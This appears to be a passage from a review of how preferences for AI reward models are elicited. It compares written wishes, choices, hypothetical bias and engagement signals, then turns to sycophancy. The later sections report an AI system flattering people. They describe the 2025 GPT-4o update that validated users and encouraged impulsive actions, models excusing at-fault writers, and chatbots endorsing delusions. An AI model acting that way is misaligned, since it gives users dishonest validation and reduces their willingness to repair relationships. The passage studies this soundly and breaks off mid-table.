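Written statements can cover situations that are missing from the comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an open question in PRISM about how an AI should behave. One person wanted no aggressive language "unless expressly requested". To learn that exception from comparisons, a developer would need pairs in which the user had asked for aggressive language, and a reward model with a feature for aggressive language that was requested. Other people wrote rules about what an AI should never do, or wanted different behaviour around children.

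A stated reason can rule out explanations that a choice leaves open. The person who preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa could have said in a few words whether they chose it for its accuracy, length or caution.

But people don't always know what influenced them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the reasons PRISM participants gave with measurable features of the answers. The reasons closely matched how people judged the chosen answer on the quality they named, but were only weakly related to features such as length. Yet people tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative may be reporting their impression correctly without knowing that length helped create it.

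### What people ask for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the 1,500 PRISM answers by the values they mentioned. Respondents most often asked for truthfulness (49%), followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%). People disagreed about some traits. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. For safety guardrails, the shares were 65% and 23%.

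People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and one asked for all worldviews to have "equal weight". Others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed claims, and others wanted facts even when they were unpopular. These standards conflict on questions such as whether a vaccine is safe. A system that follows expert consensus would give a clear answer, while one that gives every view equal weight would not. *PRISM-X* (2026), which also groups people's written preferences, separates factual correctness from honesty and from admitting uncertainty.

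Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such different meanings. The conflict is real, but its extent is unclear, because most people who asked for truthfulness used only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Many of them may have no view on how to settle a disputed claim.

The percentages also understate how many people hold each value, because the answers averaged only 40 words and people wrote whatever came to mind. Only 21% mentioned protection from harm, but when asked directly in the same survey how important safe responses were, people gave an average rating of about 80 out of 100. A model that assumed people didn't care about values they hadn't mentioned would be wrong about most of them. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance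 and 1 is perfect agreement).

People's concrete requests predict their ratings better than their abstract priorities do. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The weight people gave length had no detectable relationship with how they ranked abstract qualities such as creativity and factuality.

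Even the concrete requests barely improved predictions. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding people's requests and other feedback from their other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their written wishes for an AI raised it by 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The method used the wishes crudely, by measuring how similar each answer's text was to them. An answer can follow a request for brevity without resembling it, so a language model given the wishes as instructions might improve predictions more.

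### Written prompts against choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences better in words or through choices. Their analysis covers 267 Americans, each of whom made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices still in view, each person wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them, then made 13 new choices. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices, one using only the person's earlier choices and the other using only the prompt.

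The bonus payment came from a lottery chosen by either the person or one of the AIs, so people had a reason to choose sincerely and to write a useful prompt. Because both the choices and the prompts could affect the bonus, the experiment compares what people write with what they choose, and does not test whether they behave differently when nothing is at stake.

| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
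|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the prompt's average accuracy only if they came from harder questions, because most people answer the easy ones the same way.

The choices were the better guide for 46% of people, the prompt was better for 28%, and the two tied for the other 27%. Ellis and Huang also asked each person which of the two should guide an AI acting for them. When one was the better guide, 56% of people picked it, which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.133). Most people picked the one they expected to do at least as well, so the mistakes came from wrong expectations.

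Choices had a larger advantage over prompts for people whose decisions broke the rules of expected utility. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so the person should go for the same prize both times. Among people who showed no such reversals, choices and prompts did about equally well. Each reversal, up to the maximum of four, added about 1.5 points to the advantage of choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are harder to put into words.

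### How far the lottery result goes

The three-point gap is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, equivalent to 9.6 rather than 9.2 correct predictions on 13 questions. It looks larger relative to the 65% that Claude achieved with no information, since the prompt added six points to that score and the choices added nine.

The test also favoured choices, because the new questions were close variants of the old ones. Two of them were earlier questions with the prizes multiplied by ten. An AI with the old choices could look for the most similar question and repeat the answer, while the prompt had to contain a general rule. This advantage cannot explain the whole gap, because Claude's own prompts also had to contain general rules and did about as well as the choices.

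Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Effort may also matter, since people had to spend only a minute on the prompt and wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's prompts averaged 1,546. The difficulty is not unique to people. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results held, but the prompts GPT-5.4 wrote from the same choices did no better than the human ones.

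The split between people is weaker evidence than it seems. The two copies of Claude made different predictions on 25% of the questions, or about three per person. Suppose that choices are slightly better for everyone, to the same degree. To produce a three-point gap, the copy with the choices must be right in 56% of those disagreements. If each disagreement is independent, luck alone then produces a split like this:

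| Disagreements per person | Choices better | Prompt better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Observed | 46% | 28% | 27% |

The observed split falls between the two calculated ones, so it does not show that a quarter of people are consistently better served by prompts. The reversals are better evidence that people really differ.

The same noise affects the finding that people could not pick the better guide. If luck largely decided which guide did better on 13 questions, nobody could have known in advance which one to pick. About 195 people had a better guide to pick, and 56% of them picked it. The 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 63%, so people may still have some ability to choose well.

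Choices between lotteries are also unusually easy to learn from, because the options differ only in prizes and probabilities. A standard economic model that describes each person mainly by their attitude to risk predicted 75% of the new choices, about as many as Claude did. Someone who wants help with emails may care about tone, length, what to leave out and how to address a particular colleague, and thirteen comparisons could not cover all of that. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks an AI for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a very long layover. Past bookings might have revealed the dislike of layovers, but only if the traveller had once paid more to avoid one. The traveller could have ruled out long layovers in a few words, if they had thought of it.

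## How hypothetical answers compare with real choices

Ellis and Huang's participants knew that one of their lottery choices might determine their bonus. Most people who supply preference data have no such stake. A survey respondent can say they would pay $12 for a mug without having to buy it, and an annotator can prefer a twelve-step plan for cutting household bills without having to follow it. Economists have measured hypothetical bias, the gap between hypothetical answers and real choices, almost entirely with prices and votes rather than the answers of AI systems. However, many of their survey questions have the same form as an annotator's comparison.

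### Measuring the difference

Researchers ask the same question once with no consequences and once with real money or a binding result. They can put both versions to the same people or one version to each of two groups. The real version needs a procedure in which nobody gains by misreporting. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a common one, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. Each person names the highest price they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone who named at least that price must buy at the drawn price, and nobody else may buy. Suppose a mug is worth $8 to someone. Naming $12 risks having to buy it for $10, and naming $5 risks losing the chance to buy it for $6, so the best answer is $8.

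The usual measure is the average hypothetical price divided by the average real price. If one group says it would pay $12 on average and another actually pays $8, the ratio is 1.5, an overstatement of 50%. Averaging cancels out much of the random inconsistency in people's answers.

A second measure compares how much weight people give each attribute in hypothetical choices and in real ones. Studies that use it are much rarer because they need real decisions in which the attributes varied and the researcher knows what people were told about them.

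### Why the published factors differ

People typically overstate what they would pay by much less than a factor of two or three, according to Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They reported that economists widely believed the higher figures, and a 2001 meta-analysis of 29 studies by List and Gallet had put the average at about three. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, later confirmed the lower value with far more data.

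| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt (consumer goods) | 77 | 115 | 1.21 | – |

Most of the disagreement comes from a few extreme results. The ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data run from 0.76 to 25. For example, five studies with ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 9 would have a median of 1.35 but an average of 2.85, although four of them overstate by 60% or less.

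List and Gallet also included studies of how much money people would accept to give something up. Murphy and colleagues point out that two of the eight such results, both from one study, were at least 17 times the average of the others. That study used an auction for the real values and an open question for the hypothetical ones, so the difference between them may come partly from the change of method. Murphy and colleagues included only studies of what people would pay that used the same method for both the real and hypothetical values.

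Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios and converted the result back, which reduces the influence of extreme values. This method gives 1.91 for the five invented studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt also dropped two results in which the hypothetical price was eight or nine times the real one.

The published average overstatement of 21% may be too low. It comes from treating 0.189, the average logarithm of the 115 results that were kept, as a natural logarithm, but the logarithms given for the two dropped results, 0.91 and 0.96, are in base 10. If the other 115 are also in base 10, the average overstatement is about 54%, much closer to what the other analyses found.

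The type of good explains less of the bias than one might expect. A public good, such as a cleaner river, benefits people whether or not they pay, so they have less reason to pay what it is worth to them. List and Gallet found less bias for private goods, but a later meta-analysis found more. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio is 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. These medians include 171 results from surveys that used a remedy for the bias. The 291 results without a remedy have a median of 1.58 and an average of 2.52.

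Murphy and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with the stated price. Their simplest model predicts a ratio of stated to real price of 1.84 when people say $7.18, and 2.59 when they say $26.55. Part of this pattern is automatic, because overstating raises both the stated price and the ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt used the real price instead and found that each additional dollar raised the ratio by only 0.02%, an effect that was not quite statistically significant.

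Real payments can also misstate what a good is worth to people. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, notes that studies of public goods often use donations as the real payment. People may donate less than the good is worth to them because they hope others will pay, but promise a donation in a survey because they want the fund to exist. Both effects raise the ratio of hypothetical to real payments. By contrast, Loomis and colleagues once found that hunters' stated values for deer and elk licences were about 50% below what licence sales implied. A hunter who expects the survey to influence the fee has a reason to name a low figure.

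### Direct questions and choices between products

A researcher can ask people directly what they would pay for a product, or infer it from their choices between products, usually by conjoint analysis. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that direct questions were more accurate, although many marketing researchers had expected the indirect method to do better because it resembles shopping and draws less attention to the price. The ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay was about 11% higher for indirect questions than for direct ones (27% higher if their values are base-10 logarithms), after allowing for differences such as the type of product and whether the participants were students.

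They suggest two explanations. People may make their first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it, which makes their answers look like a stable preference. People may also consider which product is cheaper but not how much either one costs.

Two other meta-analyses found less bias when people made choices. Murphy and colleagues found this for choice-based questions. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), the largest of these analyses with 131 studies, found it for choice experiments. The categories do not match, however. Murphy and colleagues' choice-based group includes yes-or-no questions about a fixed price, which Schmidt and Bijmolt count as direct. Penn and Hu also included public goods. None of the three analyses assigned methods to studies at random, so it remains unclear which method produces less bias.

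### Level and relative weights

For a reward model, the distinction between direct and indirect questions may matter less than what the answers are used for. Suppose a traveller can take flight A, take flight B or stay at home, with rewards of 0, −1 and 1. In a survey, where the ticket costs nothing, suppose both flights gain one unit of reward. The Plackett-Luce model then gives these choices:

| | Flight A | Flight B | Stay at home | Share of flyers who take A |
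|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real choice | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |
| Hypothetical choice | 42% | 16% | 42% | 73% |

The survey overstates the demand for flights by a factor of 1.7, but it gives the right preference between A and B. The additional unit cancels when people compare the flights, because comparisons depend only on the differences between rewards and not on their absolute level. A reward model trained on pairs of answers would therefore be unaffected by this kind of bias, but a developer who asked people whether they would use an assistant at all would get answers that contain the full bias.

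This only works if the survey adds the same amount to both options. Suppose that an additional inch of legroom is worth 0.6 units of reward and each dollar of fare subtracts 0.02, so the traveller would pay $30 for the inch. If each dollar subtracts only 0.015 in the survey, the inch appears to be worth $40. The survey would overstate the value of roomy, expensive flights relative to cramped, cheap ones, so the comparisons would be wrong as well as the level.

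A developer cannot tell from a high ratio alone which of these has happened. Indirect studies usually calculate a person's price as the highest price at which buying the product is still at least as good as buying nothing. That price rises if the survey either makes every product more attractive or makes people care less about money.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

The best test of the relative weights comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected them in a secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to estimate how much each attribute changed the rejection rate.

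In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities and analysed only the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. The survey described invented applicants by seven attributes, including country of origin, education and language skills, which closely matched those in the leaflets. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five survey designs and gave them ten tasks. They also ran one of the designs with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

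| Survey design | Average error in an attribute's effect | Largest error | Correlation with predictions from real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 points | 9 points | 0.75 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 points | 21 points | 0.58 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 points | 15 points | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.49 |
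| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one (university sample) | 7 points | 28 points | 0.23 |

In the real votes, the rejection rate was 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other attribute had nearly as large an effect. The Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, so people had a reason to hide this preference from a researcher. The survey design that showed two applicants in a table still reproduced almost all of this gap, more than ten years after the last referendum. However, it underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting 21% when the real rate was 37%.

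An average error of 2 points is fairly easy to achieve because most of the real effects were close to zero. The design that described one applicant in a paragraph had an average error of only 4 points, even though it missed the main result, finding no statistically significant effect of origin. The correlations are more informative. They compare the rejection rates predicted from the survey for the actual applicants with those predicted from the weights in the real votes. The best design had a correlation of 0.75, which means it ranked applicants much as voters did, but with noticeable errors.

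The effects agreed in percentage points, but the underlying rewards did not agree exactly because the survey's rejection rate was lower. In a logistic model, raising the rejection rate from 30% to 47% takes a change in reward of 0.73, while raising it from 14% to 31% takes 1.02. The same 17-point effect therefore implies a weight about 40% larger in the survey. If every weight is too large by the same proportion, the ranking of applicants stays the same, but a model fitted to the survey will be too confident about which of two applicants people prefer.

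The design where people had to choose one of two applicants is the closest to an annotator's comparison. It captured the penalty for origin but greatly overstated the advantage of long residence in Switzerland. One possible reason, which the results do not test, is that someone who would happily accept both applicants must still choose between them, and length of residence is a respectable reason to prefer one.

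Attention seems to account for much of the difference between designs. People who saw two applicants spent about 60% more time on the tasks than those who saw one. In the designs with one applicant, 70% to 72% of people accepted everyone, compared with 56% for two applicants in a table. The attributes have no effect on the answers of someone who accepts everyone without reading, so if half the respondents did this, a real effect of 16 points would shrink to 8. The single-paragraph design performed poorly even though it looked the most like the real leaflet.

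The university sample did worst, and its answers implied no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants. Nobody knows how these participants would have voted, so their answers may have been sincere, and the result shows only that they were poor substitutes for the voters. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less hypothetical bias in studies with only student participants, because those studies compared students' statements with what students themselves paid. A reward model whose annotators differ from its users has the same problem as the university sample, even if the annotators answer honestly.

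### Costs that the respondent does not bear

Voters gave up nothing and took no personal risk when they accepted or rejected an applicant, so the Swiss study cannot show whether the weights hold when a choice requires personal sacrifice or risk. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025), which also tries to check survey answers against behaviour, cites a theory that gives reason to doubt that they do. The theory of planned behaviour implies that intentions predict behaviour less well when an action carries a high personal risk or people have little control over it.

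Acting on an AI system's answer more often takes time or effort than money. An annotator paid to read two long answers may barely notice their length, but a user in a hurry will. An annotator who prefers a twelve-step plan may judge its content correctly but give no weight to the work of following it. This matters to the comparison because the other plan may have only three steps. When two drafts are equally long but differ in formality, the user faces little extra effort that the annotator doesn't, so the stated preference should be a better guide to what the user would choose.

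Choosing between an answer and a refusal resembles choosing between flying and staying at home. If people are more willing to accept a risky answer when they have nothing at stake, this makes the answer more attractive but doesn't affect the refusal. A developer could then correctly learn which of two answers people prefer and still set the threshold for refusing wrongly.

### Remedies and their results

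Loomis divides the remedies into those that change the survey and those that adjust the answers afterwards. The most common change is a script known as cheap talk. It tells people that participants in earlier surveys overstated what they would pay, and asks them to answer as if they were spending their own money. Loomis tallied eight estimates of its effect:

| Effect of the script on hypothetical bias | Number of estimates |
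|---|---|
| Eliminated it | 3 |
| Reduced it | 3 |
| No effect | 1 |
| Pushed stated values below real ones | 1 |

*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found that cheap talk scripts lower stated values by about 20% on average. How much this helps depends on the original bias. A 20% reduction brings a ratio of stated to real values of 1.35 down to 1.08, which is nearly right, but only brings a ratio of 2.6 down to 2.1. If people were already answering accurately, it makes them understate their values by 20%. Some studies found that the script works mainly on people unfamiliar with the product.

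A more direct way to encourage honesty is to have participants swear an oath. In one laboratory experiment, they signed a statement swearing on their honour to tell the truth. The first test was promising, and in a replication with students the oath eliminated the bias. Another method is to ask people what they think others would pay, on the theory that they feel no need to make other people look generous. This worked well in two laboratory experiments.

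Surveys with real consequences give people a reason to answer truthfully. Loomis lists three conditions for this, drawn from work by Carson and Groves: the survey must be able to influence what happens, each question must offer only two options, and everyone must be required to pay if the proposal goes ahead. Before a vote on a water supply project in a small American town, researchers told residents that their survey answers would help decide whether to hold the vote. The share who said yes in the survey did not differ significantly from the share who voted yes four months later.

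In another community, 53.5% voted for a property tax to preserve open space and historic buildings, compared with 50.7% of survey respondents. Among respondents who believed the survey would have an effect, 57.4% supported the tax, which is slightly further from the real result. This is weak evidence against the theory, since people who expect a survey to have an effect may also be more supportive of the proposal. But those respondents alone cannot explain the overall match.

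Certainty questions are used to adjust hypothetical answers after people have given them. The researcher asks everyone who said yes how sure they are, and counts the unsure answers as no. Suppose 60 people in 100 say they would buy something and 40 actually buy it. If 41 of the 60 rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, counting only those 41 gives nearly the right total. Loomis reports that this adjustment can bring stated values down to actual cash contributions. The cut-off is hard to choose, because 7 or 9 would give a different total and only real purchases can show which is right.

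Penn and Hu's larger analysis found that cheap talk, consequential designs and certainty questions all significantly reduced the bias. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 with a remedy and 1.58 without one. Researchers chose when to use a remedy, so the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. An earlier version of the analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2019), reports that remedies work better for private goods than for public ones.

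These results concern how much people say they would pay. A remedy that lowers every stated value by a fifth may leave the relative weights unchanged, including any errors in them. A developer who trains on comparisons would get more use from a remedy that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe for product studies, in which the researcher picks one of a person's choices at random and makes it binding. An assistant could ask a new user for 15 comparisons and announce that one of them, picked at random, will set the style of its answers for the next week. The user would then have a reason to consider how long the answers take to read, but only a weak one, since a careless choice might lead to nothing worse than a week of slightly wordy emails.

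## When behaviour departs from what people say they value

People who use an online service regularly make choices with real consequences. Someone who watches a ten-minute video gives up ten minutes, and the service can record this at almost no cost without asking anything. Clicks, likes, replies and time spent are usually called engagement. A person who would never sit through 15 comparisons may leave hundreds of these records in a week.

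### From engagement to a score

To rank posts for a user, a social media platform first trains a model on past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to take each kind of action on each post. It then adds up the predictions, with a weight for each action:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The algorithm's score for a tweet does the same job as a reward model, but it is learned from behaviour instead of comparisons.

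The platform chooses the weights, which can determine how posts rank. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This table shows the effect on two invented posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score with replies weighted 27 |
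|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 1% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.28 |

With the heavier weight, the insult ranks first, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo.

The developer of a chatbot has similar records, such as how long people talk to it, whether they come back, and whether they rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer can train a model to predict the thumbs-up ratings and use its predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, alone or with other rewards.

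### What a click or a reply can mean

A platform that ranks posts by engagement treats it as a sign that people want more of the same. But people click on a headline in a fraction of a second and may soon regret it. Milli and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that passive or impulsive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, is more influenced by automatic biases than deliberate choices are. People may also reply to a post because they object to it, or spend time on an app because they habitually open it on train journeys.

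Long conversations with a chatbot can be a sign of harm. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites a finding that people continued their conversations more when chatbots endorsed their delusions. A developer who rewarded longer conversations could end up rewarding those endorsements.

Behaviour also depends on what is available. If every post on the screen annoys someone, a click on the least annoying one shows only that the others were worse. The system that chose those posts can also change what people do over time. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports experiments in which engagement-ranked feeds showed too much emotional, moralising and partisan content. Participants came to overestimate how normal it was to post such content, which affected how much of it they intended to post. An algorithm that learned from what people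 then posted would partly be learning from behaviour its own ranking had influenced.

### Twitter's feed and users' answers

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out whether people wanted what the algorithm showed them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and, for every tweet, asked about the author's emotions, the reader's emotions, any political content, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

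The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations of the ratings for recent tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
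| Reader's opinion of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

As a rough guide, if the ratings followed a normal curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average engagement-based tweet angrier than 68% of the recent tweets. A difference of 0.06 would make people want it more than they want 52% of the recent tweets.

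Engagement therefore contained some information about what people wanted, but only slightly more than the time of posting did. Twitter's tests had found that the engagement-based feed led people to spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, people preferred the recent ones, so sorting those tweets by time would have matched their stated wishes better.

The survey also has weaknesses. Answering several questions about each of 20 tweets is tiring, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Labels from GPT-4 for the tweet authors' emotions and politics gave similar results, which supports the finding that the feed favoured angry tweets, but the finding about what people wanted relies on the readers' judgement alone.

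Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by people's answers, scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement-based one. But nearly all the reduction in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

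Some people want to hear mainly from their own political side even when they stop to think about it, so asking people what they want does more than filter out impulses. By contrast, earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalties may be more deliberate than preferences for one's own race or religion.

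Their pool of about 20 tweets per person may have exaggerated this side effect. The algorithm had picked half of those tweets for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Such a change may not reduce users' enjoyment much. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on the social network Bluesky in which two alternatives to engagement ranking, one of them newest first, showed people less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience.

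### Values and amplification on X

Epstein and colleagues compared X's feed with people's general values rather than with their opinions of individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed.

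They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order and −1 if one list is in the reverse order of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
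| Values in posts the user liked | – | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts from those accounts that fitted the users' values less well. It favoured posts that expressed rule conformity, tradition and the security of society over posts about caring or dependability. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04.

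The weak average correlation of −0.15 does not show that the algorithm was wrong about each user. The researchers pooled posts across users to estimate how strongly the algorithm promoted each value. If the algorithm promotes tradition for everybody, the correlation falls for every user who ranks tradition low, whatever that user clicked on.

Their explanation is that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm, which weights replies heavily, then shows them more such posts. The evidence is thin. The analysis of individual behaviour used 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism causally. The algorithm may also have learned from what is popular across the platform, which fits Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

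Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* claims more than these results support when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, matched people's values in both parties. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the problem is that the platform gave too much weight to replies, which are rare and ambiguous.

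X may since have dealt with part of this problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to the study by saying the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. He wrote that X had raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by a factor of 15, and that this cut provocative content by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, but the change is sensible because a reply to a friend is more likely to show interest than a reply to a stranger.

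### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter people sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

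A new reward can have this effect even if it is useful on most questions. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 unit above a flattering one, and the reward from users' ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 units higher. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.25. The flattering answer overtakes the frank one when the share of users' ratings passes 40%.

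OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was much the same kind of evidence as the new reward was based on, so it was unlikely to reveal the reward's main fault.

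The account does not show how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher training data, and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

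A thumbs-up, like an annotator's comparison, is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one. It differs from the written wishes in PRISM mainly in timing. People press the button just after reading an answer, when they know how it made them feel but not whether its advice was good.

### Ratings of flattery and what happens afterwards

Several experiments have since compared people's ratings of flattering answers with the answers' other effects on them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts. On average, the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

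The team then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one.

| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
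| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on these ratings would give higher scores to answers that made people less inclined to apologise.

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic test. Nobody knows who was in the wrong in those conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow up on whether anyone apologised. Cheng and colleagues published a version in *Science* in 2026 that covers three experiments and 2,405 people. In that version, a single conversation again reduced willingness to take responsibility.

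The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). After three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When they could choose between styles of answer, most still picked the flattering one, because it made them feel understood and not because they thought its advice was better. They stated this preference after weeks of experience, so longer experience alone did not correct it.

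People in PRISM asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how people react to an assistant that puts truthfulness first. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four different sets of instructions and measured how often each version still answered correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales, and another 198 used one to get feedback on their emails.

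| Version | Correct after pushback | Respect, compared with first row | Satisfaction, compared with first row | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
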